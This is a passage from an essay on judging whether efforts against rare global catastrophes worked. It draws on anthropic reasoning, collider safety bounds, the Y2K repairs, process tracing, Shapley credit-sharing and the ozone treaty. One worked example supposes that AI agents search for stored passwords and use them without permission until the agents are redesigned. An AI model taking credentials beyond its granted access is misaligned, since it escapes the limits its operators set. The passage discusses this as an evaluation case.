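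Whether survival counts as evidence matters more when the record is long. Thomas discusses an estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, based on the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed. If the risk had been 7 in 100,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. They worried that this was misleading, because a species that needs a long time to develop science will always find that it has already survived for a long time. The correction they tried would make the whole 200,000 years worthless as evidence if humans had only just become able to study their past. Thomas replies that humans might have died out before reaching that point, so their survival is evidence too. When he includes it, he gets the original estimate.

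### Evidence from other planets and old stars

People who still worry about the anthropic shadow can look for evidence in places whose destruction would have left us alive. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) does this for cosmic events that might destroy a planet. None of the other planets in the solar system has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

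This check does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could watch it destroy another star, because the light from that event would arrive at the same moment as the collapse itself.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed to estimate how rare catastrophes such as vacuum decay must be. If they were common, few regions of space would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of when habitable planets formed, reduced the number of later ones to allow for regions already destroyed, and calculated how often an observer would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. They concluded with 95% confidence that the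 average time before a catastrophe is over 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is over 1.1 billion.

Thomas redid the calculation counting survival as evidence and got 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence. The philosophical dispute over whether to count it therefore changes the result by less than a factor of two, and on either view cosmic catastrophes are too rare to worry about.

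Tegmark and Bostrom then applied their limit to particle accelerators, which some people feared might set off the same disasters. An earlier safety report suggested that natural particle collisions would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Dividing one in a billion by 1,000 gives an upper bound for accelerators of one in a trillion a year.

### The cosmic-ray bounds for RHIC

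That safety report concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States. The main fear was a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter and grow until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think this impossible, but they also looked for evidence that it had not happened in nature. The Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of bombardment by cosmic rays (fast particles from space), and a team led by Busza used this to calculate an upper bound on the risk from RHIC. A second team, led by Dar, used the observed rate of supernovae, since strangelets would also destroy stars.

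Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied their bounds by the world population of 6 billion.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

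These figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. They are all compatible with a risk of zero, and Kent says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But he argues that if a bound is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. He doubts that any government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people.

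The physicists had been much more relaxed about the risk. Dar's team wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, although if the risk were as high as their own bound allowed, it would be expected to destroy the Earth about once in that time. In the first version of their paper, Busza's team wrote that even bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew this and said that theory alone was convincing enough, but a theoretical argument can also contain a mistake.

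Kent later noticed that the Moon's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Busza's team had set their bound at the level of risk where cosmic rays would have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet during the Moon's lifetime. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. The rule of three sets the bound at an average of three events, which lowers that chance to 5%. By that standard, all the Moon bounds should be three times higher.

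Kent reads British radiation rules as accepting at most a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, this makes the acceptable risk of killing everyone about 10^−15 a year, and Tegmark and Bostrom's later bound is still 1,000 times higher than that. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, suggested the looser test of whether a risk is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent was not persuaded, because an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year would not be excused by the fact that everybody dies eventually.

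If a government had cancelled RHIC as a precaution, the cancellation would have averted at most 120 expected deaths by the supernova bound, and quite possibly none. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it gives an evaluator no reason to credit the cancellation with any benefit.

### New technologies

RHIC is an unusual case because cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions in nature many times. For this reason, Ćirković and colleagues treat physics disasters as an exception to their view that deep history generally reveals little about dangers that humans create. Natural hazards are easier to study using evidence from beyond Earth, since astronomers can count nearby asteroids with telescopes instead of relying on craters, and can watch stars explode in other galaxies. But cosmic rays provide no comparable evidence about nuclear weapons or AI systems, and Tegmark and Bostrom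 warn that their bound does not cover disasters that become possible only with new technology.

For unprecedented catastrophes, the only other trials would be other civilisations, and nobody has observed one. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) tries to learn from their absence by modelling machines that copy themselves and spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, making each galaxy they reach uninhabitable. If more than about one galaxy in a million had launched such machines, they would have filled half the universe by now. Since we are here, they are presumably rare, though this argument again relies on our own survival. It also doesn't explain why they are rare. Other civilisations may never have arisen, may have decided against building the machines, or may have destroyed themselves first. An evaluator of AI safety work would want to know how many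 civilisations built advanced AI and how many of them survived it, but neither number is available.

Thomas's argument cannot fill the gap, because survival is evidence only about dangers people have faced. Humans have lived with volcanoes and asteroids for 200,000 years, but they spent nearly all of that time without computers, let alone advanced AI.

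## Comparison groups, natural experiments and single-case tracing

A comparison group, such as the areas that received the RTS,S malaria vaccine later, lets an evaluator observe something close to the counterfactual (what would have happened without the programme). The two groups have to be alike in other ways that affect deaths, and random assignment makes this likely. The programme also must not affect the comparison group. If vaccinated children stop infecting unvaccinated neighbours in that group, for example, this spillover makes the comparison understate the benefit.

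A programme against a global catastrophe has no comparison group, because there is one world and everyone in it shares the outcome.

### The number of worlds a trial would need

Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a programme halves this to 0.5%. An evaluator with a supply of identical worlds could run the programme in some of them and not in others. She might accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the halving if it is real (the power). The number of world-years she needs in each arm of the trial, where a world-year is one world observed for one year, is

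n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, this gives about 4,700 worlds in each group. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. She would expect about 47 catastrophes in the worlds without the programme and 23 or 24 in those with it. In a much smaller trial, chance could easily hide the difference or produce one like it.

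The same formula applies to a disease that kills 1% of children a year, and a health service could find 4,700 children for each arm without much trouble, though it would need more if the deaths clustered. For a global catastrophe, there is no second world to use as a comparison. Comparing our own world with itself would take 4,700 years without the programme followed by 4,700 years with it, and nothing else could change in the meantime.

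An evaluator needs far more data when the catastrophe is rarer or the programme is weaker. Detecting a halving of a 0.1% annual risk would take about 47,000 world-years in each arm, and detecting a one-tenth cut in a 1% annual risk would take about 148,000. To detect the effect of the programme that cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 9% over a single period, an evaluator would need about 13,500 worlds with the programme and as many without it.

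### The Y2K date change

Sometimes a threat reaches the whole world at once but people prepare for it to different degrees, as happened with Y2K. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, called Y2K a "large-scale social experiment" because every society faced the same threat on the same day. Researchers call such an event a natural experiment because circumstances, rather than an experimenter, sort people into groups.

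The people in charge of the Y2K repairs had no doubt that the work had prevented serious failures. John Koskinen coordinated the American effort from the White House. He said in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that if everybody had stopped work two years before the date change, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and payroll systems would not have functioned.

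*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) put the cost of Y2K work at an estimated A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued before 2000 that most of this work was unnecessary. Even the cost is uncertain. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, attributes the $500 billion figure to a Newsweek journalist and also gives a research firm's estimate of $320 billion. Koskinen thought $200 billion was more likely, roughly double the US Commerce Department's estimate for the United States alone. Some of that money bought computers to replace ones their owners would have replaced within two or three years anyway.

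Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. In the first hour, the worst failure reported in Australia and New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) reported that elsewhere electrocardiograph machines stopped working and American intelligence satellites were out of action for hours, but no country suffered a major disruption to critical services.

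The officials who had run the repair programmes took the outcome as proof of their success. Quiggin pointed out that they could have claimed success whether or not the programmes were necessary. He looked instead at people who had done little. In Italy, the official body responsible for Y2K did not meet until February 1999. Most of Eastern Europe had more pressing problems and almost entirely ignored the issue. In November 1999, a British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. These countries got through the night about as well as Australia did.

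CNNfn's *Y2K bug bites small firms* (1999) reported a survey of American small businesses with equipment that needed checking. By October 1998, 40% had dealt with the problem and another 19% intended to. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reported that an estimated 1.5 million small firms never prepared, and that most of them had no serious trouble. On the first working day of 2000, the government's help centre for small businesses received about 40 calls, roughly as many as on the days before.

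Quiggin concluded from this that most of the money was wasted. He thought that, for all but a few critical systems, organisations should have waited for faults to appear and then repaired them, a policy known as "fix on failure".

He also argued that they could have known this by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year, and a consultancy, the Gartner Group, expected 35% of all Y2K failures to occur during 1999, which would leave about twice as many still to come. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. By the rule of three, however, a count of zero is compatible with an expected number as high as three, and three failures in 1999 would imply five or six in 2000, still far short of the collapse of society. The argument is weaker for power stations and telephone networks, which have no financial year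 and so had not yet been through the change.

### Replies to Quiggin

Koskinen argued that poorer countries had few problems because they depended less on computers. Many of their power and telephone systems had dials and manual controls that did not use the date. Quiggin accepts this explanation for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, because old programs were the most likely to store years as two digits.

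The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations to help governments share information, compared spending in 50 countries after adjusting for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Because of the adjustment, fewer computers can't explain the gap, although simpler ones might explain part of it.

Spillovers probably explain more. In 1996, repairing a line of business software cost one or two dollars, and people expected the price to exceed four dollars by 1998. It fell to a few cents instead, because programmers had built tools that automated most of the work. Late starters also learned what they could ignore. Koskinen's favourite example was lifts, which engineers tested for about a year before concluding that they had no problem. A country that spent a tenth as much as another may therefore have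 done more than a tenth of the repairs.

In Italy, outsiders did some of the repairs. Umpleby reports that when the national coordinator finally began calling the main utilities, they told him the problem was already fixed. Multinational companies had been working with the utilities because their factories in Italy needed Italian electricity, and apparently nobody had told the government. According to Goodwin, the £1.6 million that people quoted as Italy's entire spending covered only the coordinator's office and left out billions spent by government departments and businesses. Italy was a poor comparison group because it had received much of the treatment.

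Spillovers can badly distort the result. Suppose two countries would each have 1,000 serious failures if nobody anywhere made repairs. The first spends heavily, works out which equipment is at risk, publishes a list, and ends up with 10 failures. The second uses the list, spends very little, and ends up with 20. The first country's spending averted 990 failures at home and most of the 980 averted in the second country, but someone comparing the two would conclude that it averted only 10.

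Quiggin answers that if copying was so effective, Australia should have copied too. That's a fair criticism of Australia, but not every country could have waited for somebody else's list. The comparison measures how much difference one country's extra effort made when others were already working hard, not the averted burden, which is the difference the whole effort made.

People may also have repaired faults without telling anyone. The Senate committee noted that neither companies nor countries had any incentive to report problems. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Russia and others set some clocks back to an earlier year, which hid the fault without removing it. Rankin argues in *Rankin On Thursday* that one country with major problems, the Gambia, is enough to prove the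 fault was real. I agree, but one country doesn't help much in estimating how many others would have had the same trouble.

Unreported faults can be evidence for either side. If thousands of firms had faults and repaired them before customers noticed, fix on failure worked for those firms, as Quiggin says. In surveys before 1 January 2000, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard of almost none of them.

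### What the Y2K comparison settles

The small firms are the best evidence for Quiggin's view. There were about 1.5 million of them, and they mostly succeeded or failed independently of each other. If even 1% had been unable to operate, that would have been 15,000 firms, and the help centre would have been busier than it was. It seems safe to conclude that most small firms did not need an expensive programme of checks.

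This doesn't carry over to banks. Organisations with the most to lose prepared the most, so the unprepared were mainly those with little at risk. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when doctors give a drug only to their sickest patients, because untreated patients may do just as well even if the drug works. The unprepared firms also had working banks, telephones and electricity because other people had repaired them.

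For large systems, the better evidence came from engineers who set the clock forward on a test system and watched what happened. Koskinen said that Los Angeles County had examined thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped. A manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's told Goodwin that its tills would have "stopped dead". Both sources had a programme to defend, but anyone with one of the unrepaired systems could have checked their claims by running the same test.

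Testing also showed that some fears were wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips (the small processors built into other machines) to fail. By the end of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. Koskinen estimated that there were 30 to 50 billion of these chips, so the expected number of failures fell from about a billion to about 400,000. An evaluator who subtracted the actual failures from the earlier forecast would have credited the repair programme with averting about a billion chip failures, nearly all of which would not have happened even without repairs.

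Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K*, where he admitted that the dispute would probably never end and said that almost nobody had done serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits. Replying to programmers who disagreed with him, he accepted that repairs to critical systems in large organisations had been worthwhile, and objected mainly to the time and money everyone else had wasted. The programmers conceded that there had been some overkill. By then the two sides were fairly close on which repairs had been useful, but neither could say what would have happened if nobody had made any.

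### A shared outcome

*Y2K successful practice for AI alignment* presents Y2K as a model for preventing an AI disaster. It also mentions the sceptics' evidence that countries and companies that did not invest in prevention had few problems either. Sceptics could not make this comparison for a global AI catastrophe.

Suppose five of ten AI companies take strict precautions. If any of the ten causes a catastrophe that kills everyone, the staff of the careful companies die too. If none does, all ten companies survive. Both groups have the same outcome either way, so the measured difference between them is always zero, whether the precautions are useless or cut the chance of causing a catastrophe by 90%.

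An evaluator could instead count the catastrophes each company causes. But the count is zero for all ten companies until the first catastrophe, and nobody would survive that to compare them. She could compare the companies' smaller accidents, but then she has to show that fewer small accidents mean a lower risk of a large one.

Before 2000, many people worried that Y2K failures in one country would spread to others through power, telephone and trade networks. If they had, failures in Italy would have caused failures in Australia, and comparing the two countries would have been pointless. The comparison provides some evidence only because each country's failures mostly stayed within its borders.

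### Process tracing and contribution analysis

Evaluators often have to judge a programme from a single case, such as one peace agreement or one change in the law. Without a comparison group, they try to reconstruct how the result came about.

Contribution analysis, developed by the Canadian evaluator John Mayne, is one way to organise this work. The evaluator writes down the chain of steps by which the programme was supposed to have its effect, gathers evidence on each, and lists other things that could have produced the same result. She then looks for more evidence wherever the account is weakest. If the evidence supports the steps and the alternatives do not explain the result by themselves, she concludes that the programme contributed to it, but she cannot estimate by how much.

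Process tracing tests the individual steps. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named its best-known tests. In a hoop test, the evaluator looks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if the explanation is true. Finding it helps only a little, because it might exist anyway, but its absence seriously weakens the explanation. In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but its absence means little, because true explanations usually lack such evidence.

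The evaluator can express both tests as likelihood ratios, like the 1.011 for a quiet period, and multiply her odds by them.

Suppose a research programme finds that a company's AI agents sometimes search for stored passwords and use them when they lack permission for a task. The company later redesigns the agents so that they cannot reach the passwords, and the failure disappears. An evaluator wants to know whether the research caused the redesign or the company's engineers had already planned it. She starts with even odds between the two explanations and assigns the following probabilities.

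| Evidence | Chance if the research caused the redesign | Chance if it did not | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the engineers had the finding before they decided | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun: an internal design record gives the finding as the reason | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.6 |

If she discovers that the engineers had not seen the finding before they decided, her confidence falls from 50% to 9%. If they had seen it, her confidence rises to 66%. If she then also finds the design record, her odds become 1.9 × 20, or 38 to 1, and her confidence rises to 97%. Without the record, it would be about 54%. (The probabilities for the design record have to assume that the engineers already had the finding. Otherwise she would count the same fact twice.)

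These probabilities are judgements, and a generous evaluator can easily get them wrong. Companies like to cite outside research for decisions they have already made, because it looks responsible. If the chance of finding such a record without any real influence is 20% instead of 2%, the ratio drops from 20 to 2, and her final confidence is 79%. The emails and recollections she relies on also often come from people who want the credit.

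Next she has to check that the redesign removed the failure. Suppose the old agents used a stored password in 40 of 1,000 test runs and the new ones in none. By the rule of three, the new failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If engineers put the old design back and the failure returns, she can be confident that the redesign, rather than some other update, removed it. She has now traced the finding to a design change and that change to the removal of the failure, which is solid evidence that the research changed practice.

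She still doesn't know whether the change averted a catastrophe. The probability that it did is roughly

P(research caused the redesign) × P(redesign removed the failure) × P(the failure would have led to a catastrophe)

The tracing raised the first factor from 50% to 97%, and the tests brought the second close to 100%, but neither reduced the uncertainty about the third. If the third factor is 1 in 100 and the catastrophe would have killed 8 billion people, the research averted about 78 million expected deaths. If it is 1 in a million, the research averted about 7,800. Even a perfect archive of the company's emails would not narrow this range.

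There is no smoking-gun evidence for the third step because the events in it never took place. The only later observation is that no catastrophe has happened, which is as weak as the evidence from any other quiet period. A catastrophe stopped while already under way would leave more evidence, but most safety research aims to remove a fault long before that stage.

Y2K investigators had an easier job. Umpleby's account of Italy works like process tracing. If outside help explains why Italy had so little trouble, the utilities should have been able to say before 1 January 2000 that they had made the repairs, and they did. An engineer can also trace some of the harm from the fault, since a shop may be unable to sell food when its tills stop. Tracing the effects from stopped tills to a wrecked economy is much harder. The Cooperation Center complained that people who warned about unrepaired systems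 too often failed to ask "So what?" With embedded chips, a "failure" often meant only that managers received incorrect information while the machine kept working.

### Dividing the credit

Several programmes may together prevent a catastrophe. The share credited to any one programme was already the least certain number in the vaccine example, and it is even less certain when one programme is a backup for another.

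Suppose a dangerous AI system would certainly cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, but two safeguards are in place and either would be enough. If an evaluator imagines removing only the first safeguard, the second still prevents the catastrophe, so she concludes that the first has no counterfactual effect. The same reasoning applies to the second, so she credits neither, even though the catastrophe would have happened if both had been absent.

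The opposite problem arises when a result needs both contributions. If fixing a power station required both Italian engineers and a foreign company's list of faulty parts, removing either would have left the station broken. Each therefore gets full credit for the repair, and the total comes to 200%.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides credit into shares that always add up to 100%. The evaluator adds the contributors one at a time, notes how much each changes the result, and averages over every possible order. With the two AI safeguards, whichever is added first prevents the catastrophe and the other contributes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. The engineers and the list also get half each, since whichever is added second completes the repair.

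The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share credit, but a poor guide to what to fund. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% with no safeguards. Safeguard A alone would remove all of it, and safeguard B alone would cut it to 1%. The Shapley value gives A 5.5 percentage points of the risk reduction and B 4.5. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, B's share is 360 million expected deaths averted. But if A is in place and certain to work, switching off B would cause no deaths. A funder of B who knows this should spend the money elsewhere. If A's funder reasons the same way about B and also withdraws, the risk goes back up to 10%, so the two funders need to talk to each other first.

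In practice, engineers build backups because nobody is certain that a safeguard will work. If A had a one-in-ten chance of failing, B would be worth having even on the strict counterfactual test, because it would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.1%. In a population of 8 billion, that would avert 72 million expected deaths.

All of these calculations start from the 10% figure. The Shapley method also requires the risk under every combination of programmes. There are four combinations for two programmes and 1,024 for ten, and we can observe only one of them.

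## Simulating the world without the programme

When nobody can observe the world without a programme, an evaluator can sometimes calculate what would have happened in it. She needs to know how the harm comes about and to have measurements of each step. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Researchers call the world without the treaty the "world avoided".

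Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet (UV) radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1970s, scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in fridges and spray cans, release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer has never collapsed worldwide, so evaluators have no base rate, and every country shares the same atmosphere, so they have no comparison group. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, call the results of analyses that compare possible policies "unverifiable", because a government can choose only one policy and nobody sees what the others would have done. That word is a little too strong for the ozone layer, since scientists can check many of the steps in the analysis separately.

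### From spray cans to skin cancer

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a computer model to estimate how many Americans the treaty saves from skin cancer and cataracts. EPA's *Updating the Atmospheric and Health Effects Framework Model* (2020) describes the model's five steps.

| Step | Calculation | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Total for 16 ozone-depleting chemicals | Air samples and industry records for the past, scenarios for the future |
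| Ozone | Ozone lost as chlorine rises | Satellite measurements from 1980 to 1990 |
| UV at the ground | Radiation that gets through the remaining ozone | Physics of how ozone absorbs light |
| Exposure | Lifetime dose by age and county | Monthly doses from the UV step, added up over the years |
| Disease | Extra cases for each increase in dose | Health records, animal experiments and census data |

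For the ozone step, the modellers extend a straight line:

ozone in year t = ozone in 1980 + (A/B) × (chlorine in year t − chlorine in 1980)

A is the change in ozone between 1980 and 1990 at a given latitude and time of year, and B is the rise in chlorine over the same decade, 438 parts per trillion. If ozone fell by 3% at some latitude in that decade, the model subtracts another 3% of the 1980 level for every further 438 parts per trillion of chlorine.

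The disease step uses a dose-response relation, which gives the change in disease for a given change in exposure:

cases with extra UV / cases without = 1 + b × (relative increase in lifetime UV dose)

For squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, b is about 2.6, so 5% more UV over a lifetime means 13% more cases. For melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, b is about 0.54, and the same increase means 2.7% more cases. Researchers estimated the melanoma figure from American health data and the squamous cell figure from experiments on hairless mice. They could study the effect of stronger UV without a collapse of the ozone layer because the sun is already stronger in Texas than in Minnesota, and people in both places get skin cancer every year.

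Madronich and colleagues published the main results in 2021. They compared a scenario with the treaty and its later amendments to one with no controls, and modelled everyone born in the United States between 1890 and 2100 to the end of their lives. The EPA also gives totals counted only up to 2100.

| Avoided in the United States | Lifetimes of people born 1890–2100 | Cases up to 2100 only |
|---|---|---|
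| Skin cancers | 443 million | 104 million |
| Skin cancer deaths | 2.3 million | 550,000 |
| Cataracts | 63 million | 15 million |

All but 11 million of the 443 million cancers are types that rarely kill. More than three-quarters of the total would occur after 2100.

### Checks against the real world

Instruments at 17 sites between the Arctic and the South Pole measured UV from 1996 to 2018. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* reports that the trends were small or undetectable, as simulations of the world with the treaty had predicted. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* says that UV would have risen by up to 20% between 1996 and 2020 in the latitudes where most people live if there had been no treaty. Nobody can measure UV in a world without the treaty, but the measurements could have contradicted the prediction for the world with it.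 If UV had kept rising steeply after emissions fell, the scientists would have had to look for another cause.

The EPA also compared its model with cancer records. For the years around 2010, the model gives 70,000 melanoma cases a year, and health officials recorded 63,000. This agreement hardly tests the ozone part of the model, though the EPA takes it as a reason for confidence in its projections. Even at the projected peak in 2036, the model attributes only about 1,000 melanomas a year to ozone depletion. Leaving ozone depletion out would have lowered the model's figure for 2010 to about 69,000, which is slightly closer to the record.

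Lee-Taylor, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Ozone-Depleting Substances on Ultraviolet Radiation and Skin Cancer Rates*, adapted the model to Australia, where people are exposed to about 24% more harmful UV than Americans. Based on the dose-response relation, Australians should get squamous cell carcinoma at 1.5 to 2 times the American rate, but the actual figure is six times. They should have at most 7% more cataracts, but they have three times as many. Lee-Taylor and colleagues think that skin type, behaviour and diagnosis probably explain much of the gap. These differences matter less to the treaty estimate, which compares one simulated American population with another, but they show how much factors other than UV affect the number of cases.

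The value of b is also uncertain. The original estimate for melanoma had an error of ±0.02, which covered only how well the line fitted the data. Later researchers raised the error to ±0.4. If b could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.94, the EPA's estimate of 1.5 million melanoma deaths could range from about 400,000 to 2.6 million.

### Beyond the measured range

These checks all cover conditions close to those people have lived in. At the latitudes of the southern United States, the increase in UV from ozone depletion peaked at 4–5% in the early 1990s. In the simulation without the treaty, UV triples by 2080. Lee-Taylor told Hosansky (2021), in *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits*, that after this point "our calculations for the health impacts start to break down". The EPA is more cautious and has no confidence in its results under the "catastrophic conditions" that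 it says begin just after 2065. By then, it has extended a line based on one decade of satellite data so far that it has to set an arbitrary minimum for ozone.

The ozone step has some independent support. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* describes several studies that simulated atmospheric chemistry and movement instead of extrapolating a trend, and they also found enormous ozone losses by mid-century or later.

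The disease step has no similar support. The EPA's straight-line relation simplifies a curve in which cases are proportional to the dose raised to the power b. For a 5% increase in UV, the straight line gives 13% more squamous cell carcinomas and the curve gives 13.5% more. If the lifetime dose triples, the straight line gives about six times as many cases and the curve gives 17 times. American cancer records can't show which is closer, because they include no population that gets three times the average dose.

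The model also holds people's behaviour constant. If UV tripled, many people would presumably cover up or stay indoors, so fewer would get cancer than the model predicts. Having to avoid the sun would be a harm too, but the model doesn't count it.

### What governments would have done anyway

In the no-controls scenario, emissions rise throughout the 21st century and nobody acts to stop them. Earlier studies made similar assumptions. Newman and colleagues, for example, assumed that chlorine would grow by 3% a year until 2065, a tenfold increase over the 78 years from 1987. Growth of 1% a year would only have doubled it.

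It is hard to believe that governments would have done nothing for a century. Scientists had warned about CFCs since the 1970s and could have gone on measuring ozone without a treaty. The United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Governments also strengthened the treaty as the evidence improved. According to ACOM, an atmospheric chemistry laboratory whose scientists helped develop the EPA's model, the original 1987 version still allowed runaway ozone depletion, and the later changes roughly doubled the health benefits. Without a treaty, governments would probably have responded to the same evidence in some other way.

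In the vaccine example, the research got credit for only three years, because another group would have produced the same vaccine by then. In the 443 million figure, the treaty gets credit until the last person born in 2100 has died, as if countries would never have banned CFCs without it. If they would have done so by 2030 anyway, the treaty's averted burden could be far smaller.

Acting late would have prolonged the damage. CFC-12, one of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, stays in the atmosphere for 102 years on average, so 61% of the amount present when emissions stopped would still be there 50 years later. A few countries also couldn't have solved the problem alone while others kept increasing production.

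The EPA designed its model so that users can enter other emissions scenarios, and they could easily run one in which controls began in 2000 or 2030. Deciding which scenario would have happened without the treaty is much harder, because that depends on politics rather than chemistry. The 443 million is therefore an estimate of the benefit of preventing a century of uncontrolled emissions by any means. The treaty's share of that benefit is unknown but probably large.

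### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate from a simulation is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true, which is the only one of these numbers that a safety report normally gives. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is flawed, and if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then:

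P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times higher than in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. With 8 billion people alive, cancelling the experiment would avert about 8,000 expected deaths instead of 8.

Ord and colleagues have some evidence for the first 1-in-1,000. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Mistakes can enter an argument through its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which helps keep the planet hot. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the right physics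 but left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The second 1-in-1,000 is much harder to defend. Most mistakes in a safety report would not make a catastrophe likely, and there is no data on world-destroying experiments from which to estimate how often they would. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a million, the total risk is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues agree that the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is the hardest number to estimate. Their formula is a good reason to distrust a one-in-a-billion estimate that rests on a single argument, but it doesn't establish that the true risk is one in a million.

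Ord and colleagues argue that when a report's risk estimate is already close to zero, a mistake is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that the correction hardly matters for a risk of 10%. It also matters little for the ozone estimate. If there were a 5% chance that the whole model was wrong and the treaty had prevented nothing, the expected number of cancers avoided would fall only from 443 million to 421 million.

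### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had already answered this fear with three arguments. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. One that did not evaporate would have to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous in the LHC but harmless when cosmic rays produce it, and current physics suggests it could not. Even if both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

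Ord and colleagues approve of this structure because each argument covers cases in which the earlier ones are wrong. If each had an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But the arguments are unlikely to be fully independent, since a single mistake about black holes could undermine more than one of them.

Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report should not be the final word. They took 1,000 expected deaths as an example of an acceptable limit. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the limit requires

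P(X|not A) × P(not A) < 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Even if only one such argument in 10,000 had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They argued that nobody had justified a number that low. But it doesn't seem unreasonably low, because a flaw in a paper about black holes doesn't make the collider more likely to produce a black hole that could swallow the planet.

They cite the safety report for RHIC, the earlier collider at Brookhaven, as evidence that experts miss serious flaws. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the report did not account for observation selection effects. If Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, this omission was not a flaw. Kent's discovery that some of the RHIC bounds were too low by a factor of three is a better example.

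CERN went ahead without a disaster, but one more quiet period can't settle the argument.

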